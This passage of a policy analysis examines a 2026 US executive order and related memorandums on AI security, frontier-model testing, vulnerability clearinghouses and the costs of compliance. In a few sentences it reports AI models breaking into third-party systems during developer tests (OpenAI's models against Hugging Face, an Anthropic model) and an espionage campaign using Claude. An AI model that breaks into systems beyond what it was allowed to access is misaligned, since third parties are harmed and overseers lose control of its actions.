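The first row counts as Thwart because it appears under the heading "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI", although a well-defended network resists attackers of every kind. In the grant provision, "AI vulnerability detection" could mean using AI to find flaws or finding flaws in AI. The first reading is more likely because the surrounding provisions are about defensive tools.

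No provision in the order has Secure as its main purpose. The closest is a condition on early access that requires the government to protect a developer's model from leaks and insiders while the government has access to it. The order has no instructions for developers on how to protect their own models. Its opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the later provisions sets out how.

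The order mainly addresses what AI models can do to other systems. The Action Plan, written a year earlier, paid more attention to attacks on AI, and Mythos is the likeliest reason for the shift. The shift was a reasonable response to an urgent problem, since a hospital with unpatched servers is exposed whether or not anyone protects the models. But leaving out protection for the models weakens the order's early access provision, which gives the government a head start on a dangerous model only while the developer controls it. If a thief copied the weights during testing, the thief could have the model before the hospitals and banks chosen for early access did.

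### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order directs the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, CISA and ONCD, and with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

Capable models make each of these jobs harder. Suppose three AI companies scan the same banking program in one week and together report 900 possible flaws. Many would be duplicates and some false alarms, but the maintainers, perhaps a team of four, would have to read them all. A clearinghouse could merge the duplicates, test the rest and pass on the 20 that mattered most.

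Patching has its own risks. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times in November, describes recent outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies caused by patches for flaws that AI had identified. A patch that fixes a flaw in a payment system can also stop the system working, so someone has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of a rushed patch.

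### What counts as a covered frontier model

A "covered frontier model" is one whose ability to carry out cyber operations passes a threshold. Both the test and the threshold come from the classified benchmark. The NSA's director consults CISA, ONCD and others, then decides which models qualify. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The order's definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "frontier". The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order cites an intelligence-community definition, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks. The order's test is secret and measures only hacking ability. A model that was excellent at chemistry but poor at finding software flaws would not be covered, even if its chemistry abilities were dangerous.

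Outsiders can't easily tell how often new models will meet the threshold. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, saying that the framework covers only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The order doesn't include that limit, and nobody outside the process can check whether the benchmark does.

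Participating developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's statement that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Developers may have good reasons to keep their own agreements private, but the secrecy means this framework can't gain force the way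 NIST's documents can, because courts and insurers can't hold a company to a standard they can't read.

### The statement that no licensing is created

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule and can release its model the same day. Cairncross said the administration had tried to avoid making the order regulatory, according to CyberScoop.

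But the statement only prevents agencies from using that section as a source of licensing power. It doesn't restrict Congress or the powers agencies have under other laws. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, as noted in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which places technical specialists in government jobs. A developer could therefore face no licensing requirement at home and still need the government's permission to serve customers abroad.

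### The companion memorandum

The order's companion is NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, which Trump signed on 5 June. Some accounts confuse it with NSPM-12, which is dated a week later and covers the cybersecurity of national security systems in general.

Much of the Secure material missing from the order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It defines AI security by the same three properties as NIST, from design through deployment. It gave the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the NSA until 3 October to draft a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices. By the same date, the NSA's AI security centre was to help develop partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. These partnerships may include joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. One threat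 the memorandum lists is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one.

The memorandum also defines AI incident response to include both technical malfunctions and attacks. NIST is considering separate guidance for each, so a national security agency may end up with a single process for incidents that NIST covers in two documents.

Another provision treats the supplier as a possible threat. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. For the Pentagon, this protects availability and integrity, but it also removes some of a developer's usual safeguards. Anthropic responded to the espionage campaign on Claude by banning accounts, but a developer under such a contract could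 not ban its military customer. If the developer found a serious prompt-injection weakness, it might have to wait for approval before updating the model.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the policies to become contract requirements. The memorandum will probably affect the companies that sell to agencies more than the agencies it is addressed to.

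The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) imposes requirements more directly. National security systems must meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the committee that governs those systems decides otherwise. The rule may not cover most of NIST's AI work, however, because the Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays are guidance documents, which NIST distinguishes from standards. The committee could settle the matter by adopting those documents itself.

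Together, these documents impose the firmest AI security duties on the military, the intelligence agencies and their suppliers. A civilian agency with a chatbot still depends mainly on general federal security law, SP 800-53 and OMB's memorandum. The appliance company has almost no binding federal duties specific to its assistant's security.

### What happened to ONCD's framework

ONCD does not appear to have published its "AI security policy framework" by early December 2026, ten months after Cairncross announced that work was under way. The administration does not seem to have announced its cancellation either.

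The plan Cairncross described, to build security into American AI products, may have become part of another policy. According to Horizon, ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, which produced a framework, but that framework instead arranges for the government to see models early. The joint strategy required by NSPM-11 is a closer match because it is about baseline practices for securing AI and ONCD gets to review it, though it covers only national security agencies.

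*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, lists the cyber strategy and the March proposals to Congress among the steps that came before the order, but does not mention an AI security framework from ONCD. MeriTalk reported that on 29 September Cairncross was still looking for "pathways" to better-protected systems.

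The general plan for secure AI products most likely stalled because the administration had to respond quickly to Mythos, a model that could attack other systems. Cairncross left in November. The new director, Kirsten Davies, was previously the Pentagon's chief information officer and could revive the framework.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which has about 85 staff, can't issue directives to agencies as CISA can. Its framework would have needed an OMB memorandum, a CISA directive or a contract clause to become binding. Frazier cites an earlier analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that the law creating ONCD gave its director responsibilities "but few authorities" beyond those the president already had. Frazier proposes that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, using wording that once strengthened the US trade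 representative.

### Who tests the models

The June order divides the work among four bodies:

- **The Treasury** leads the clearinghouse and shares the lead on the benchmark and the voluntary framework.
- **The NSA** shares that lead, and its director decides which models are covered.
- **CISA** also shares it, issues directives to civilian agencies and helps them, state governments and infrastructure operators get defensive tools.
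- **NIST** is consulted on the benchmark and the framework, through the Secretary of Commerce.

The Treasury's role surprised many observers, because it had done little on AI policy before 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and pushed for executive action because of concern that Cairncross was moving too slowly, according to a Politico report that Frazier cites.

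NIST's small role caused a sharper dispute. Its AI centre was already testing leading developers' models, yet the May draft did not even list the Commerce Secretary among those to be consulted on this part of the order. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

There are good arguments for and against having the NSA test AI models. The agency has some of the government's best technical staff and knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks. A realistic test of hacking ability may also contain working attack methods, which would be dangerous to publish. But the NSA's director also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace. A developer might reasonably worry that a model handed over for a safety test would interest the people who plan attacks, and foreign customers might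 worry too.

The need for secrecy is a strong reason to classify the test, but a weaker reason to let an intelligence agency decide the result. The NSA could write the hardest questions while NIST's centre, using staff with security clearances, managed relations with developers and decided the result. The two already work together on evaluations. This arrangement would also suit a wider range of dangers. If the next worrying model helps people make biological weapons, the NSA, which specialises in networks, will be less useful, and the Department of Energy's laboratories might be a better choice.

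Developments since June have been mixed. Commerce became more involved within weeks of the order. In October, Geller reported, Trump put the new Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, which has long worked with those infrastructure operators, is not part of the force.

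CISA's other problem is capacity. It needs people to write its directives, answer agencies' questions about them and check that the agencies comply. According to Horizon, by June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year, had no Senate-confirmed director and was on its third acting one. The order gave it more to do. In November, senators questioned Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive whom Trump has chosen to lead the agency, about proposals to cut its budget and staff further.

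## Does security slow innovation or make it possible?

The June order left early testing of AI models voluntary because the administration feared that rules would slow American developers. Cairncross, whose office reportedly led the drafting, also argued in 2026 that security helps AI spread faster. He could hold both views because "security" can mean either the protection the appliance company chooses for its refund assistant or the requirements a government places on the company.

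### Whether distrust holds back adoption

The optimistic argument is that organisations hold back from AI systems they don't trust, and that weak security causes much of this distrust, so better security would lead to more use. In March 2026 Cairncross called technical security "a fundamental piece of the ability to scale" AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

He also treated security as a selling point abroad, where the United States is urging non-aligned countries to avoid Chinese technology. Cheap equipment, he said, "comes with a giant back-end bill". Western governments have largely shunned the Chinese 5G suppliers Huawei and ZTE for fear of backdoors. This shows that distrust can close a market to suppliers, although governments rather than ordinary customers made that decision.

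For ordinary customers, the evidence comes from surveys, and companies with something to sell paid for many of them. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) presents the consultancy's own survey. 24x7 reported a survey by Apono, which sells software for managing access, and Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported one by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents. Governments have asked similar questions. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, used a US Census Bureau survey, and the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry used figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office.

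| Survey | Whom it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, through people who handle AI risk, governance or investment | Nearly two-thirds named security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling agents |
| Apono, in 24x7 | Cybersecurity leaders | 98% said security and data concerns had slowed projects, added review steps or narrowed them |
| CrewAI, in Digital Commerce 360 | 500 senior executives | All planned to expand their use of agents in 2026, though security was a top concern |
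| Census Bureau, in Smith | North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months | About 22% cited privacy or security; 63% said AI didn't apply to their work |
| Eurostat, in the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry | EU firms that had considered AI and decided against it | 53% cited data protection and privacy; 70% cited a lack of expertise |

The commercial surveys concentrated on organisations already interested in AI, and Apono surveyed people responsible for security, whereas the Census Bureau surveyed businesses of every kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function last winter, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Security may well be holding back a bank that already has 200 AI agents, but it is a poor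 explanation for why a hardware shop has none.

Percentages from a single survey also depend on which firms are included in the total. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the Eurostat results as shares of all firms of a given size, including those that already use AI. On that basis, only about 8% of firms with 50 to 249 employees cited data protection and privacy. Their concern may also be about breaking privacy law, which a company can do without being attacked.

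A bigger problem for the optimistic argument is that worried companies adopt AI anyway. Three-quarters of the senior leaders surveyed by the consultancy KPMG were concerned about the security and privacy of AI tools, and Cybersecurity Dive noted the contrast with how fast businesses were adopting them. Every executive in the CrewAI survey planned to expand adoption.

Security concerns seem to limit what companies let AI do more than whether they use it. The appliance company might buy the assistant but only let it draft refunds. Even Apono's 98% includes projects that only gained a review step, and a review that stops 200 fraudulent refunds is hardly a loss to innovation. The argument that security makes innovation possible is therefore most persuasive for agents with real authority, which is what McKinsey asked about. But a company deciding how far to trust an agent needs a way to check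 the seller's security claims, and independent checks cost money.

### Learning from the internet

At the February summit, Cairncross compared AI with the early internet. According to Washington Technology, he said the internet's builders optimised it for commerce and ease of use, but security "wasn't built into that ground level", and people have been "reverse engineering ever since". His argument assumes that adding security to the internet later cost more than including it from the start would have, that AI is still young enough to avoid the same mistake, and that we know what to build in.

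The example of the internet fits poorly with the argument that insecurity puts people off. The internet spread around the world without built-in security, which suggests that people can put convenience ahead of caution for decades. Someone who accepts both arguments could reply that online shopping could not grow until card payments were encrypted, and that other services would have grown sooner with similar protection. This reply is plausible but hard to test.

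The premise about timing is already a little out of date, since 65% of CrewAI's respondents said their organisations were using agents.

It is harder to say whether we know which protections to build in, and Cairncross's remarks point both ways. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reported that he told the Black Hat security conference in August that a set of AI regulations would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. If that were literally true of security practice, anything a company built into its products today would be useless two days later. In September he said almost the opposite, that AI development "hasn't created a new set of problems". CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reported that at the same event the FBI official Jason Bilnoski said the solutions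 weren't new either and that basic cyber hygiene was key.

Both remarks are partly right, but about different security measures. Security specialists have long known that a program should have its own account, as little access as possible and a log that it can't alter. They have no equally reliable remedy for prompt injection, and may never find one. McKinsey's results suggest that even the known measures aren't widely used. Only about 30% of organisations reached the third of its four maturity levels for controls on agents.

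The internet argument applies best to decisions that are hard to reverse. Suppose the appliance company lets its assistant use the staff's shared account, and two years later the warehouse software, the accounts package and a supplier's chatbot use it too. Separating them would mean changing four programs and how each one records its actions. Setting up a separate account for the assistant at the start would have taken an afternoon. By contrast, the company can replace a filter that screens emails for hostile text without changing anything else, so it has little reason to settle on one early and some reason to wait for a better one.

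### What requirements cost

Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation". The argument for that view is that requirements take time and money, burden small firms more than large ones, and lock in immature practices. AI security rules are too new to provide much evidence about cost, so the nearest comparisons are FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, and CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors.

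FedRAMP's director published the spending of four cloud companies in 2016. They had spent an average of $2.25 million each to get through the process, according to Federal Times (2016):

- $1.1 million on engineering;
- $500,000 on outside assessors;
- $400,000 on documentation;
- $250,000 on reviews and required updates.

Continuous monitoring then cost each company about $1 million a year. Some of the engineering presumably provided protection that the companies would have wanted anyway, so $2.25 million overstates the cost of the requirement. The documentation spending is closer to a pure cost of proving compliance.

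Later figures are no more precise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected cost estimates that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) attributed part of the range to companies and agencies calculating costs in different ways, and found little data on actual spending. A GAO official told Federal News Network that the uncertainty itself was "probably going to scare people away".

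There is direct evidence that these requirements have delayed federal agencies' use of AI. A July 2025 GAO report found that the time authorisation took had delayed access to commercial generative AI at NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. Officials at ten of the 12 agencies studied said existing federal policy might not suit generative AI or could obstruct its use. At five of them, officials said strict data security requirements might prevent some generative AI research altogether.

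The defence scheme illustrates the burden on small firms. When the Pentagon proposed the CMMC rule, it estimated that an outside assessment at the scheme's second level would cost a small company nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000 over a three-year cycle, according to DefenseScoop. That is 1.75% of revenue over the cycle for a company with sales of $2 million a year, and about 0.02% for one with sales of $200 million. The law firm Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* puts the number of affected organisations at 338,000, of which 230,000 are small businesses. The Pentagon expected the rule to cost about $4 billion a year and acknowledged a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, according to GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024).

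These figures show that requirements can be slow and expensive, but not that they have to be. In 2025, GSA redesigned FedRAMP's process under the name FedRAMP 20x, cutting documentation and automating checks. Authorisations had taken more than a year on average, and GSA (2025) says they now take about five weeks. By July, the programme had approved 114 services in fiscal year 2025, compared with 49 in all of the previous year. Its director, Pete Waterman, said this proved that "security and speed can coexist", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

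GSA then gave priority to AI services, and in April 2026 FedRAMP authorised ChatGPT Enterprise. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that public servants "should not have to wait for secure access" to advanced AI. The company was praising a security requirement it had just met, and the shorter wait made that easier.

There are reasons for caution about the five-week estimate, which comes from the agency that runs the programme. A large backlog caused part of the old delay, so some of the improvement may come from clearing it. The figures measure speed, not whether faster reviews find as many weaknesses. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* described the pilot submissions as ranging from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing".

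The claim about immature practice is true of only some rules. A rule requiring the appliance company to use one particular prompt filter would become outdated, but a rule requiring its assistant to have its own account would probably make as much sense in five years as it does today. NIST's August 2025 update to its catalogue of controls added only three entries, which suggests that general security practice doesn't expire every 48 hours. Legislators could put the lasting duties in law and let an agency revise the tests, although NIST's slow drafting suggests that the revisions would often be late.

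Having no rules can also slow companies down. In a survey commissioned by the consultancy EY, American business leaders named a lack of regulation among their barriers to using AI, alongside cybersecurity and privacy, according to CIO Dive. In the Eurostat figures, 54% of the firms that decided against AI cited unclear legal consequences. Europe has an AI law, so unclear rules may discourage companies as much as a lack of rules does.

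### Whether companies pay for their own failures

The case for keeping guidance voluntary is mostly about incentives. A company with an insecure AI system loses money and customers when something goes wrong, so it will spend as much on security as the risk justifies. It also knows its business better than an agency does. On this view, the government should supply good advice and let companies follow as much of it as makes sense for them.

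Some developers' behaviour fits the theory. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix their own security weaknesses, although no law prevented a general release. OpenAI also gave businesses and governments early access to its latest models, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026).

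The theory fails when other people bear much of the loss. Suppose a better way of storing customer records would cost the appliance company $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 2%. A leak would cost the company $100,000 in lost business and its customers a total of $900,000, mostly through scams that use their details. The company's expected saving is 8% of $100,000, or $8,000 a year, so it sensibly declines. If the customers' losses are counted too, the expected saving is $80,000 a year, well above the system's cost.

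In recent incidents too, AI developers chose how to run tests that damaged other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of the test. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into third-party systems.

Respondents to McKinsey's survey were similarly doing less about almost every AI risk than their level of concern would suggest. The gap was especially wide for personal privacy and intellectual property infringement, where the main victim is usually outside the company.

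Courts could correct this without new regulation. If the customers could recover their losses, the company would face the full $1 million and buy the system out of self-interest. But a person who falls for a scam in May can rarely prove that it came from a leak in March, and the company may go bankrupt before it pays. Liability works better when the victim is another business, such as Hugging Face, that has logs and lawyers.

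Competition also weakens voluntary caution. Frazier and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that a developer that gives the government early access ships its model later than one that doesn't. They still defended a voluntary scheme in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) because they judged the security worth the delay.

Mandatory rules aren't always followed either. Agencies must use FedRAMP-authorised cloud services, but nine of the 24 that GAO examined reported using unauthorised ones. GAO could count those nine because a requirement existed, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of companies that ignore NIST's voluntary AI guidance.

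### The dispute inside the White House

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order had required developers to share safety test results with the government but otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The revocation also removed two Office of Management and Budget memorandums on agencies' use of AI, according to a GAO report on how agencies buy AI. The administration said it abandoned Biden's AI security initiatives because they hindered innovation and paid too much attention to social harms such as misinformation and bias, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

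Only the first of those is an argument about security and speed, since someone could accept the second and still want stricter rules against data poisoning. The administration had issued replacement memorandums by April 2025, so agencies were not free of requirements for long.

The administration's early language made its later plans harder to explain. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that the administration's tone had been "no institution of guardrails". By May 2026 the administration wanted to test powerful models before their release, and the official said it had no better word for that than "guardrails".

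Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and some company executives were already flying to Washington when the White House called off the ceremony. Sacks had seen the draft and at first signalled that he could accept it. Late the night before the ceremony, he began to object that a voluntary review might become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which draws on the Washington Post and Politico. He then called Trump. The Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also helped to persuade Trump. Musk and Meta both denied it, saying the conversations took place after Trump had decided.

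Trump told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker" to America's lead over China. A source quoted by Axios in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called it "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who fear catastrophe from AI. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies thought its 90-day review was far too long. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, so government testers might have had to examine all six at once.

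Trump also faced pressure from the other side, including from some of his own supporters. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that abandoning even a voluntary process would lead to regulation "that's indiscriminate and panicked later", after an attack. They also thought that large companies might hesitate to use new models without an orderly way to check them, which is Cairncross's argument about trust applied to government testing.

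Trump signed the revised order less than two weeks later, with the review cut to 30 days. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Anthropic publicly called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI".

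The shorter review answered the complaint about delay. It did nothing about Sacks's main worry, because the May draft already stated that it created no licensing requirement. No wording could remove that worry entirely, since a later president can replace an executive order. The worry also had some basis. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration has since circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies producing the most advanced models, though that draft has stalled.

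By September Cairncross described the relationship between speed and security differently. He said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and "trying to balance" running fast with protecting those systems. In February he had wanted nobody to see security as friction, but balancing the two implies that they sometimes conflict. He also reversed the argument about trust, saying that staying ahead of adversaries gives defenders time to repair old weaknesses, so innovation makes security possible.

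However, a lead in AI improves security only if people use the time to fix vulnerabilities. A hospital with unpatched servers gains nothing from a six-month American lead unless it patches them in that time. A faster race could even leave the hospital worse off, because new models would find flaws in its software sooner.

### Facts and responsibilities

Researchers could check the facts behind several of these disagreements. The Census Bureau could ask firms which AI projects they had cancelled or narrowed over security, as well as what worries them. FedRAMP could compare the weaknesses later found in services it approved in five weeks with those found in services that took a year. Companies could report what they spend on documentation separately from what they spend on protection. Sacks fears that voluntary schemes will become mandatory, and researchers could examine whether earlier schemes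 did.

Better data wouldn't settle who should bear the risk. Even if everyone accepted the figures for the appliance company's customer records, one official could conclude that the company should spend $30,000 to protect people who had no say in how it stored their addresses. Another could object that an industry-wide rule would also bind a shop with 40 customers, where the same $30,000 would be wasted. Exempting small firms would spare the shop the expense but leave its customers exposed.

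The 30-day review raises the same problem on a larger scale. The developer loses a month of sales, and the benefit goes to hospitals and banks that might otherwise first encounter the model when an attacker uses it against them. Opponents of any wait are asking hospitals to carry a risk so that American AI can move faster, while supporters of mandatory testing are asking developers, and everyone who would have used the model that month, to accept the delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the drawbacks of even a 90-day wait were "worth bearing", but they conceded that reasonable people could disagree.
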